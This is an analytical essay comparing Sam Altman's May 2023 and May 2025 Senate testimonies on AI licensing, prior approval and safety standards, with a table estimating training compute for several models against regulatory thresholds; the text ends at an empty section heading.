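# Sam Altman's 2023 and 2025 Senate testimonies and what they show about safety at OpenAI

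## The two hearings and the company before them

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In May 2023 he suggested to a United States Senate subcommittee that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a license, which the government could revoke. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Licensing is one form of such approval. Lima-Strong (2025), who introduced the second hearing's transcript for the website Tech Policy Press, saw a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some of his peers.

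Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI's charter committed the company to "maximizing the safety of AI systems". If he later argued against the kind of safeguard he had once proposed, safety arguments may have lost influence inside OpenAI, or may never have had much. The change may also reflect his circumstances, since different senators asked the questions, a different party ran the Senate, and OpenAI had become a much larger business.

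### The Judiciary hearing, 16 May 2023

The first hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", took place on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Democrats held the Senate, so Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior Republican. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Altman to testify at Senate hearing next week* (2023), it was Altman's first public appearance on Capitol Hill, though Blumenthal said at the hearing that he and Altman had already spoken privately.

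Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not wait again until the harm was done. He called the session the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

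Two other witnesses testified alongside Altman. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the industry, wanted a cabinet-level body for AI and access for outside scientists to systems before their release. He also criticized OpenAI, saying it had promised to work free of any need for financial return but seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft", its main investor.

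The mood at the 2023 hearing was warm. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". That slightly overstated the witnesses' enthusiasm, because the industry already had reservations about regulation in 2023. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press that day, noted that Altman and other technology leaders had welcomed some form of oversight but warned against rules they considered heavy-handed.

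### The Commerce hearing, 8 May 2025

The second hearing took place on 8 May 2025 before the full Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, under the title "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Fortune (2025) counted it as Altman's first appearance before Congress since the 2023 hearing. Republicans now held the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the committee, with Maria Cantwell of Washington as ranking member.

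The 2025 hearing had a different purpose. In its advance notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee proposed to examine how "removing regulatory barriers on the AI supply chain" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. Cruz and Blumenthal both drew on the history of the internet, but they took opposite lessons from it. Cruz said that Washington had deliberately regulated the early internet lightly, that Europe had not, and that the American economy had pulled far ahead as a result.

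All four witnesses were executives: Altman; Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, an operator of AI data centers; and Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft. None of them had Marcus's role. Their companies also did business with one another. In *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record of the hearing, Su describes "deep partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI", and Smith explains that most of Microsoft's Copilot assistants start from OpenAI's models. Witnesses with such business ties have little reason to contradict one another, and none did on the question of prior approval.

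Fortune described the senators at the 2025 hearing as "largely friendly and deferential", though several Democrats pressed for technical standards or consumer protections. Only one senator, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, appears on the attendance lists for both hearings.

### What a hearing record contains

A Senate hearing produces four kinds of testimony, and a witness may not make the same points in all of them. The first is the written statement, which a company can draft and revise before the hearing. The second is the oral opening, which lasts a few minutes and need not follow the written statement.

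In 2025, Altman's spoken opening differed from his written statement. Partway through, he said that Cruz had inspired him, left his script and told a story about learning to program in the attic of his childhood home in St. Louis. He didn't mention safety or risk in the opening. His written statement included a passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defined as a system able to handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He wrote that AGI's full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe" and that AGI would bring new risks. Someone who only watched the hearing would get a different idea of what he thought worth telling Congress than someone who only read the statement.

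Senators then ask questions, in rounds of seven minutes each in 2023. The answers are the least rehearsed part of the record. When Hawley asked that year why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, Altman replied, "please forgive my ignorance. Can't people sue us?" In 2025, Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman agreed with the premise, saying it would be "disastrous". Neither his written statement nor his opening that day had mentioned prior approval. By contrast, he raised the licensing idea in his 2023 opening, before any senator had asked him a question.

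After a hearing, senators can send further questions, which the witness answers in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied to four senators on 22 June 2023, five weeks after testifying. He still supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. The passage is identical in his answers to John Kennedy, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat. Such repetition usually means the company agreed on the text, so the written answers are a good guide to OpenAI's official position in the summer of 2023, but probably a poorer guide to what Altman himself would have said unprompted. The 2025 record also includes Altman's later written answers to nine senators.

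In 2023, Blumenthal swore in the witnesses, which he explained was the Judiciary Committee's custom. The 2025 record contains no oath. Cruz introduced the four executives and then recognized Altman for his opening statement, and the separate transcript that Lima-Strong introduced shows the same sequence. Perjury requires an oath, but knowingly lying to a congressional committee during an investigation or review is also a federal crime. In any case, the difference matters little here because the statements at issue are mostly opinions about policy, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove false under either law.

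### OpenAI in 2023 and in 2025

ChatGPT had been public for less than six months at the time of the first hearing. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March, after what Altman described as more than six months of evaluations and outside testing. He told Hawley that the company was not yet training a successor. OpenAI also had too few GPUs, the specialized chips its models run on, to meet demand. When asked about products built to capture attention, Altman said, partly joking, that OpenAI would love people to use ChatGPT less "because we don't have enough GPUs".

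Two years later he reported more than 500 million users a week, and cited an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT had become the fifth-biggest website in the world. He had come to Washington from Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners were building what he said would be the largest AI training facility in the world. Abilene was the first site of Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Altman had announced the project in January alongside President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. The partners intended to raise and spend the $500 billion over several years.

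Because it had grown so much, OpenAI wanted more from government. In his 2023 opening statement, Altman asked for no material help. In 2025 he wanted faster permits for power and data centers, entry for highly skilled researchers, chip production in the United States, and legal clarity about how OpenAI could train its models and offer its services. When a senator asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what they needed from Washington, Altman answered, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy."

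The company's legal form was changing as well. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, at one hundred times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Altman relied on this "capped-profit" structure in 2023, when he told the subcommittee that OpenAI was "an unusual company" and "governed by a nonprofit".

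By May 2025 OpenAI planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Such a company issues ordinary shares, with no ceiling on returns, and its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The first version of the plan, published in December 2024, would have taken control away from the nonprofit. On 5 May 2025, three days before the Commerce hearing, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. At the hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio thanked Altman for "agreeing to stick to the principles of nonprofit status". The company completed the conversion that October. In his 2025 written statement, Altman again called OpenAI "not a normal company", but he didn't mention the nonprofit, which had been his main evidence for the claim in 2023.

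### Washington between the hearings

In the months after the first hearing, federal policy moved some way toward oversight. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Its most direct demand on companies like OpenAI was that they notify the government if they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not require a license or give any agency the power to stop a release.

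In 2025 Cruz said the order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications. He also blamed it for inspiring state bills, the best known of which was California's SB 1047. Donald Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. A company that supported licensing in May 2023 was a step ahead of the administration, but by May 2025 the same proposal would have put it in open disagreement with both the White House and Cruz, who chaired the committee it was addressing.

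The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a reportedly much lower cost, and anyone could download it. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT in download rankings and American technology shares had dropped sharply. Cruz asked all four witnesses how much this had mattered. Su and Smith rated its importance as somewhere in the middle. Intrator thought it was "a starting gun" that made the wider public see China as a serious competitor. Altman answered, "Not a huge deal", although he had told Cruz earlier that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time".

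Blumenthal had already used rivalry with China as an argument in 2023, when he rejected a pause in AI development because "We have adversaries that are moving ahead". He was arguing that work should continue while Congress wrote rules, whereas Cruz used the rivalry in 2025 to argue against the rules themselves.

How far do Altman's positions of May 2023 and May 2025 conflict, after allowing for differences in wording, audience and circumstance? And does any remaining change show how often, and how far, safety arguments altered OpenAI's decisions when they ran against speed, revenue or rivalry?

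## The licensing agency Altman proposed in May 2023

Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal in answer to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy asked the three witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might damage it by regulating it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked what two or three rules each of them would make as king or queen for a day.

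Altman proposed three measures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. First, he would create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. Second, he would write safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape to computers outside its developer's control. Third, he would require audits by independent experts, so that the company and the agency would not be the only ones judging whether a model met the standards.

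A developer would need a license before building a model above the threshold. It would test the finished model against the standards, outside auditors would check the results, and a model that failed could not go on sale. A developer that broke the rules could lose its license. Altman didn't say who would make the final decision on each model, but he described tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed into the ...". If the agency decided which models passed, developers would need its approval before each release.

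### How firm the proposal was

Altman was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" matters a lot because a registration rule only requires a developer to tell the government about a model, whereas a licensing rule lets the government refuse permission. Congress could have followed the written suggestion by setting up only a register. In his spoken opening, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing together with testing, and didn't mention registration.

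He did not mention a new agency in either text. In writing, he suggested setting standards through "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organizations would develop and update the safety requirements.

Marcus was the first witness to call for an agency, in reply to a question from Durbin. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, then asked Altman a series of leading questions about the idea. Graham compared the agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. Altman agreed that developers should need a license ("We've been calling for this"), said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency, and agreed that it should be able to revoke licenses. When Kennedy later asked his question, Altman put the agency first on his own list.

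In his written answers that June, Altman supported licensing outright, having earlier asked the government to "consider" it. He again left out the agency.

So support for some form of licensing was OpenAI's considered position. Altman proposed a domestic agency with power to revoke licenses only in his spoken answers to senators, two of whom had more or less invited the idea. He gave the same answer twice, and led with it the second time without being forced to, so it was not a slip. But the strongest version of the 2023 proposal, which people usually compare with his 2025 testimony, went further than anything OpenAI submitted to the subcommittee in writing.

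### What a license would have required

In June, Altman cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where licenses are common, but their licenses work quite differently. A bank gets a charter and then makes loans without asking permission for each one, while a drug company needs approval for every new drug. If an AI license worked like a bank charter, OpenAI would qualify once and then release models as it saw fit, subject to inspection. If it worked like drug approval, OpenAI would need a government decision before every major release.

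Altman's remarks support both interpretations. He wrote in June that license holders might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards", which sounds like a charter with conditions. But when Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, compared building AI systems to building nuclear reactors, each of which needs its own license and independent tests, Altman called it "a great analogy".

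The tests themselves were also unfinished. In a written follow-up, Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied by describing how OpenAI made release decisions. A safety board reviewed any model likely to be much more capable than those already released. Models similar to existing ones skipped the board but might still go through other evaluations. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as how often a model must refuse requests in a risky category. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it believed was safe enough.

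That reasonably describes a company's judgment, but an agency could not have adopted it as a rule. For the dangerous capabilities, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing of that model, and wrote that standardized evaluations were still an active subject of research at OpenAI and its competitors. Congress would have had to create the agency first and leave it to work out the tests, when most of the people who knew how to design them worked for the companies the agency would regulate.

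Blumenthal raised this problem at the hearing. He had spent most of his career in enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, and he said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". Kennedy had asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job", and offered to recommend other people.

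### Which models would have needed one

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover everything the technology might do. Altman told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for when models approached AGI, which he thought might take a long time. Hirono had brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images to address that sort of problem, and Hirono pointed out that this would not require a licensing scheme.

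For existing products, he also backed rules that would let people know when they are talking to an AI, have independent testers publish scorecards on a model's accuracy, and let users keep their data out of training. He told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In June, Altman proposed that a new liability law divide responsibility among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to what each controls.

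Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked how a law should define what it regulated. Altman wanted intensive licensing for the most powerful models and a different framework for startups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to download and modify. He did not want to exempt small developers from everything because, as he told Welch, "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". He also warned that an agency might slow American companies until China overtook them, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller firm could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, and critics later made that charge against OpenAI's own proposal.

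Altman offered Ossoff two ways to decide which models would need a license. The easiest, he said, would be a compute threshold, which would have to change over time and might have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he considered harder to apply but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes, and a model that could help create new biological agents.

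The persuasion example fits badly with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Marcus had then cited research, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views shifted after they used an opinionated language model. Taken literally, the persuasion threshold would have covered GPT-4 and weaker models. Altman presumably meant persuasion beyond some level, but he didn't specify one, and there is no agreed unit for measuring persuasion.

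Altman told Ossoff he would rather follow up with a more thoughtful list than answer off the cuff. The published record contains no written answer to Ossoff, although OpenAI may have replied to his office privately. In his June answers, Altman instead set the threshold at models more capable than those already shown to be safe. This threshold rises each time a developer shows a stronger model to be safe, and it could apply to the next generation of models, well before AGI. He listed "precisely how to define such models" among the questions still open.

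Capability tests could not have been the only basis for licensing, because Altman wanted licenses for development as well as release, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers do know roughly how much compute they are about to use, because they have to buy or rent it. According to the June answers, OpenAI's internal rules already had its safety board review models with much greater expected capabilities, and a common reason to expect them was that the company had used far more compute. A licensing law could have worked the same way, requiring developers to apply for a license if they planned to use enough compute, and then using capability tests to determine what they could release.

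### The compute threshold in numbers

Altman never named a figure for the compute threshold. It is still possible to estimate who would have needed a license under different figures, using a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

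Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the Llama 3 70B model that Meta released in 2024, takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Governments later adopted two training-compute thresholds that show where officials thought the frontier began. The European Union's AI Act, which OpenAI lobbied over during drafting, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Neither threshold triggers a licensing requirement, though developers above the European one must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

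OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, has estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The other figures below come from applying the rule to the model sizes that developers have published.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
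| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta, 2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Unpublished | Unpublished | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

In May 2023, a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have required only OpenAI to get a license, for a product it was already selling, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have required nobody to get one. Altman told Hirono that existing models should be outside the scheme, which implied a threshold above GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore have supported his proposal without putting any current product at risk. But OpenAI was also among the companies likely to cross such a threshold first, and Altman told Welch that the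 regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google.

Llama 3.1 405B, a later model, shows how hard the line would have been to maintain. It used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute, and Meta let anyone download it. Altman had wanted to spare open-source developers because he assumed they would stay well behind the frontier. Once one of them caught up, the agency would have had to choose between exempting open-source developers and enforcing the threshold. Revoking a license also does little about copies people have already downloaded.

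DeepSeek's R1 illustrates Altman's point about efficient algorithms. R1 is built on DeepSeek's V3 model, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training V3, a third of the European threshold and roughly a sixth of the GPT-4 estimate. R1 nearly matched the best American systems in early 2025, yet a threshold set just above GPT-4 in 2023 would not have covered it.

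### An agency for the whole world

Durbin worried that an American agency would have no power over systems built abroad. Marcus had suggested an international agency for AI, and Altman supported the idea. He said the United States should lead and act first, but that only something global would be effective. He offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

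Altman conceded that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because training a top model takes specialized chips, few companies can make or buy enough of them, and the United States has power over those companies. When Graham raised China, Altman became less definite, saying the institution didn't "necessarily have to be a world organization" as long as some set of controls had global effect.

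Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, developed the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

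They wanted an international authority for any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking compute and electricity use might make this enforceable. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and one option they listed was an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. Altman had not suggested such a limit to the senators. Unlike a license, it would slow down even a developer that passed every safety test.

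The three founders were much less definite about the timetable than about the authority's powers. They wrote that the world would "likely" and "eventually" need such an authority. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its future requirements, and individual countries could follow. Altman had told Kennedy he would simply create an agency, but in this sequence it came second, after voluntary action. In his June answers, Altman also put voluntary commitments on testing first, "even before new laws are fully implemented".

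OpenAI rejected "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for less capable systems. Its founders thought existing models posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling those risks seemed appropriate. The senators would have found this comparison odd, since Blumenthal and Durbin had both based their case on the failure to regulate social media. Altman had himself replied "Me, either" when Durbin said he wasn't sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out.

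Quartz observed that an international AI regulator might run into difficulties like those the IAEA had faced, and that it was unclear which models would fall below OpenAI's threshold. The second point is more damaging to the proposal because, without a figure or an agreed test, a government could accept the whole post and still not know whether the next model from OpenAI or Google needed a license.

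### What IBM and Marcus wanted instead

Montgomery objected to the agency's basic design because she thought that regulating the technology apart from its uses would be "a serious error". In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which a person can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend on what they are for, and her "precision regulation" would treat AI the same way. A company offering a chatbot that recommends restaurants would have few duties, while one using AI to help decide who gets credit, housing or a job would have to assess the system's effects and test it for bias.

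Graham could hardly believe that IBM didn't want a new agency. Montgomery told him that some tools might "potentially" need a license, but that regulators already had authority in their own fields and Congress should build on that. She didn't want the work of creating an agency to delay rules for harms that were already happening. When Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said that the existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, she agreed. She also agreed with Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. But Montgomery (2023) returned to her original view in an opinion piece for The Hill, where she wrote that America had "a checkered history" with new agencies and should make better use of the ones it had.

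Hirono gave the best reply to IBM's approach. A person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud, so a regulator can't sort general-purpose models by use as it might sort loan-review software. IBM's approach works well where an organization uses AI for a known purpose, and employers and lenders are already responsible for discrimination whether or not software was involved. But it does little about the dangers Altman named to Kennedy and Ossoff, such as a model that can copy itself onto other computers or help someone design a pathogen. It makes sense to test for those abilities before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

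Marcus supported a licensing agency but proposed a different trigger for review. He wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of drugs, before any company released a system to about 100 million people. The developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. The agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could order a recall. In his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus added that the companies should pay for inspections, including random audits.

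Marcus's version would have affected OpenAI much sooner. ChatGPT had reportedly reached 100 million users early in 2023, so a major new release would have needed a review, however far off AGI was. Marcus was also willing to regulate small projects such as Auto-GPT, an open-source program that outside developers had built a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins. Auto-GPT could go on the internet and write code with little supervision. Marcus wanted an external agency to check such a product for cybersecurity risks before release. Altman's exemption for less capable and open-source systems would probably have covered it.

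### The worst fear and the pause

Early in the questioning, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs in his answer, saying he expected GPT-4 to automate some entirely and was optimistic about the ones that would replace them.

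Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never told the senators what was, and that it was "germane to find out". Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* used the phrase "existential risk" twice and said the international agency should focus on that risk.

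Altman may have held back because talk of extinction would have sounded far-fetched in a Senate hearing, or because he knew it would make the headlines. Either way, his reticence weakened the case for licensing, which makes much more sense as protection against a rare catastrophe than against job losses or false information. The senators spent most of the morning on those two subjects. Near the end, Altman remarked that the discussion had mostly been about current risks and asked for time on what more capable systems might do.

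Hawley then asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, "spiritually, not literally", and said he would rather hold back very large deployments until developers had made good safety cases. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Altman said OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 in the next six months, so a pause would have affected it little, but he still thought the letter's framing was wrong. He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months after the first six.

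Altman preferred audits and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". This was a stronger demand than the one he had made to Kennedy, which was for tests before release. An agency enforcing it could stop a company from building a model at all until the company met the standard. Altman said he expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it didn't understand and need to pause. He told Hawley that it had so far found nothing that would stop it from training the next model.

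## The light-touch rules Altman asked for in May 2025

At the 2025 hearing Altman asked Congress for "one federal framework that is light touch" and did not mention a licensing agency. Neither he nor the senators defined the phrase, and no bill did either. Cruz said he would soon introduce a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out AI products under relaxed rules, but had not yet released it. Readers have to infer from Altman's answers what he was asking for.

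Axios (2025) summed up the four executives' message as minimal regulation and maximum government support. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, led with Altman's warning against rules that would hold the country back. Both accounts are fair, but in several answers Altman also accepted rules or urged caution.

### What "light touch" meant

Cruz used the phrase first, to describe Washington's approach to the early internet. He cited Congress's deregulation of telecommunications in 1996 and a 1998 law he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, passed so that state laws could not stifle online trade. The 1998 law ran for three years, and Congress kept extending it until it made the ban permanent in 2016. It stopped most states from taxing internet access and from singling out online sales for special taxes. States could still regulate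 online businesses in other ways, so the law is a weak precedent for barring them from regulating AI altogether.

Altman accepted the comparison. He told Tim Sheehy, a Republican from Montana, that the country needed "an approach like the internet" again. Over the next three hours he gave some details. He wanted one set of federal rules in place of many state ones, with the same rules for every developer, and he wanted companies to be able to understand the rules and still move quickly. He also wanted industry to work out technical standards before any government body adopted them, and companies to be able to release models without the government's approval.

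He also told Sheehy that "of course" there would be rules and some guardrails. But when he agreed that the law should cover something specific, it was usually a particular use of AI. Klobuchar wanted legal protection, backed by enforcement or damages, for people whose voices or faces were copied with AI, and Altman replied, "We should have all of that." He offered to work with Moreno on protecting children, and urged Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, to take seriously how much people now reveal to AI systems. Regulating particular uses is closer to what IBM's Montgomery wanted in 2023 than to Altman's own proposal that year, which put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, whatever people used them for.

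"Guardrails" could also mean OpenAI's own policies. After the hearing, Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked in writing whether AI tools needed guardrails to prevent harm. Altman answered, "Yes and we have usage policies", which a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called light touch "code for essentially no rules at all". That is too strong for deepfakes and children, but much harder to dispute for frontier models, because Altman did not name any safety duty that the law should place on the companies building them.

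### Approval before release

Altman gave his most quoted answer in reply to a leading question from Cruz. Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that Europe's regulations had killed its technology industry. He then described California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, as "overwhelmingly defeated" and compared it to a department of motor vehicles for AI.

In fact, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill also would not have required a company to get the state's prior approval to release a model. As Mowshowitz summarized it, a company training a frontier model would have had to tell the state, share its safety protocol and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Altman, whose company had opposed the bill, did not correct either point.

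Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous," according to the transcript that Lima-Strong introduced. He said that AI systems need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that lacks any one of them cannot make the best models. He worried about uncompetitive limits on training data, failure to build infrastructure or make chips at home, and rules that kept American companies from offering the products people wanted.

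Only the worry about products has much to do with approval. A shortage of chips would hurt OpenAI whether or not anyone reviewed its models, and a regulator could test a finished model without restricting its training data. Altman's real objection was to the delay. He said that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somebody else.

Cruz had asked about approval for AI in general, and Altman did not ask which models he meant. Requiring approval for every AI product would be very burdensome, and Altman had opposed that in 2023 too. He might have answered differently about a review limited to a few of the most powerful models, but he didn't make that exception. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke next and said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval, the policy Altman had condemned most strongly.

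Cruz had asked about approval by the government, and Altman defended testing by developers and outside experts later in the same hearing. Some readers took his answer to Cruz to cover more than government approval. Lima-Strong summarized it as a rejection of proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out", and Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own.

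Altman's one concrete example of the delays caused by approval requirements came from Europe. When Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, asked what had gone wrong there, Altman said OpenAI had an inside joke about announcing a great new thing that was "not available in the EU", because of a "long process before a model can go out". He said Europeans could end up consistently months behind, even when a product was quite safe.

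OpenAI did launch some products later in Europe. Its video generator, Sora, opened to Americans in December 2024 and to users in the European Union at the end of February 2025. But European law did not require a government to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The AI Act's duties for such models began to apply only in August 2025, three months after the hearing, and they involve documentation and testing rather than permission. OpenAI did have to comply with European privacy law, and a company unsure of its legal position may choose to wait. Altman's example is therefore good evidence that complicated rules delay launches, but it shows little about the effect of requiring prior approval.

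### Who should set the standards

Cantwell asked the witnesses to answer yes or no: did the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) need to set standards? NIST is a federal agency that develops measurements and mostly voluntary technical standards, and it cannot block a product. Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

In *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, Cantwell (2025) later added bracketed words, making the question whether NIST should "support development of" standards. Altman might have found that wording easier to accept. He told Cruz he was nervous about "standards being set too early", but was happy for a government body to make official what the industry had worked out. He told Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, that a bad standard could really set things back, and that the industry had yet to discover a new protocol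 as important as HTTP, which web browsers and servers use to communicate.

Industry can be trusted to find a standard like HTTP, because every company gains when its products work with everyone else's. But a company whose model would fail a strict safety test has a reason to prefer an easier test, or none. Cantwell had also been talking about protocols, so she and Altman could discuss standards at length without touching on the kind he had proposed in 2023, safety standards that a dangerous model would fail.

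Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, asked Smith whether other countries would adopt their own standards if the United States had none. Smith said this had already happened with privacy. Congress never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed two, and most sizable American companies now follow the European rules in the United States because it is more efficient. "You must do something," Smith said, though he warned against acting before standards had formed.

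Altman proposed a considerably larger role for NIST in the written answers that the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the hearing than his remark that "it can be helpful" suggested. He wanted it to advance the science of testing what models can do, which would give companies a common vocabulary for safety and security. He also suggested that it help reconcile different countries' rules for managing the risks of frontier models, and help industry agree on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks online for their users. None of these proposals would require companies to do anything.

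### Fifty states and the "learning period"

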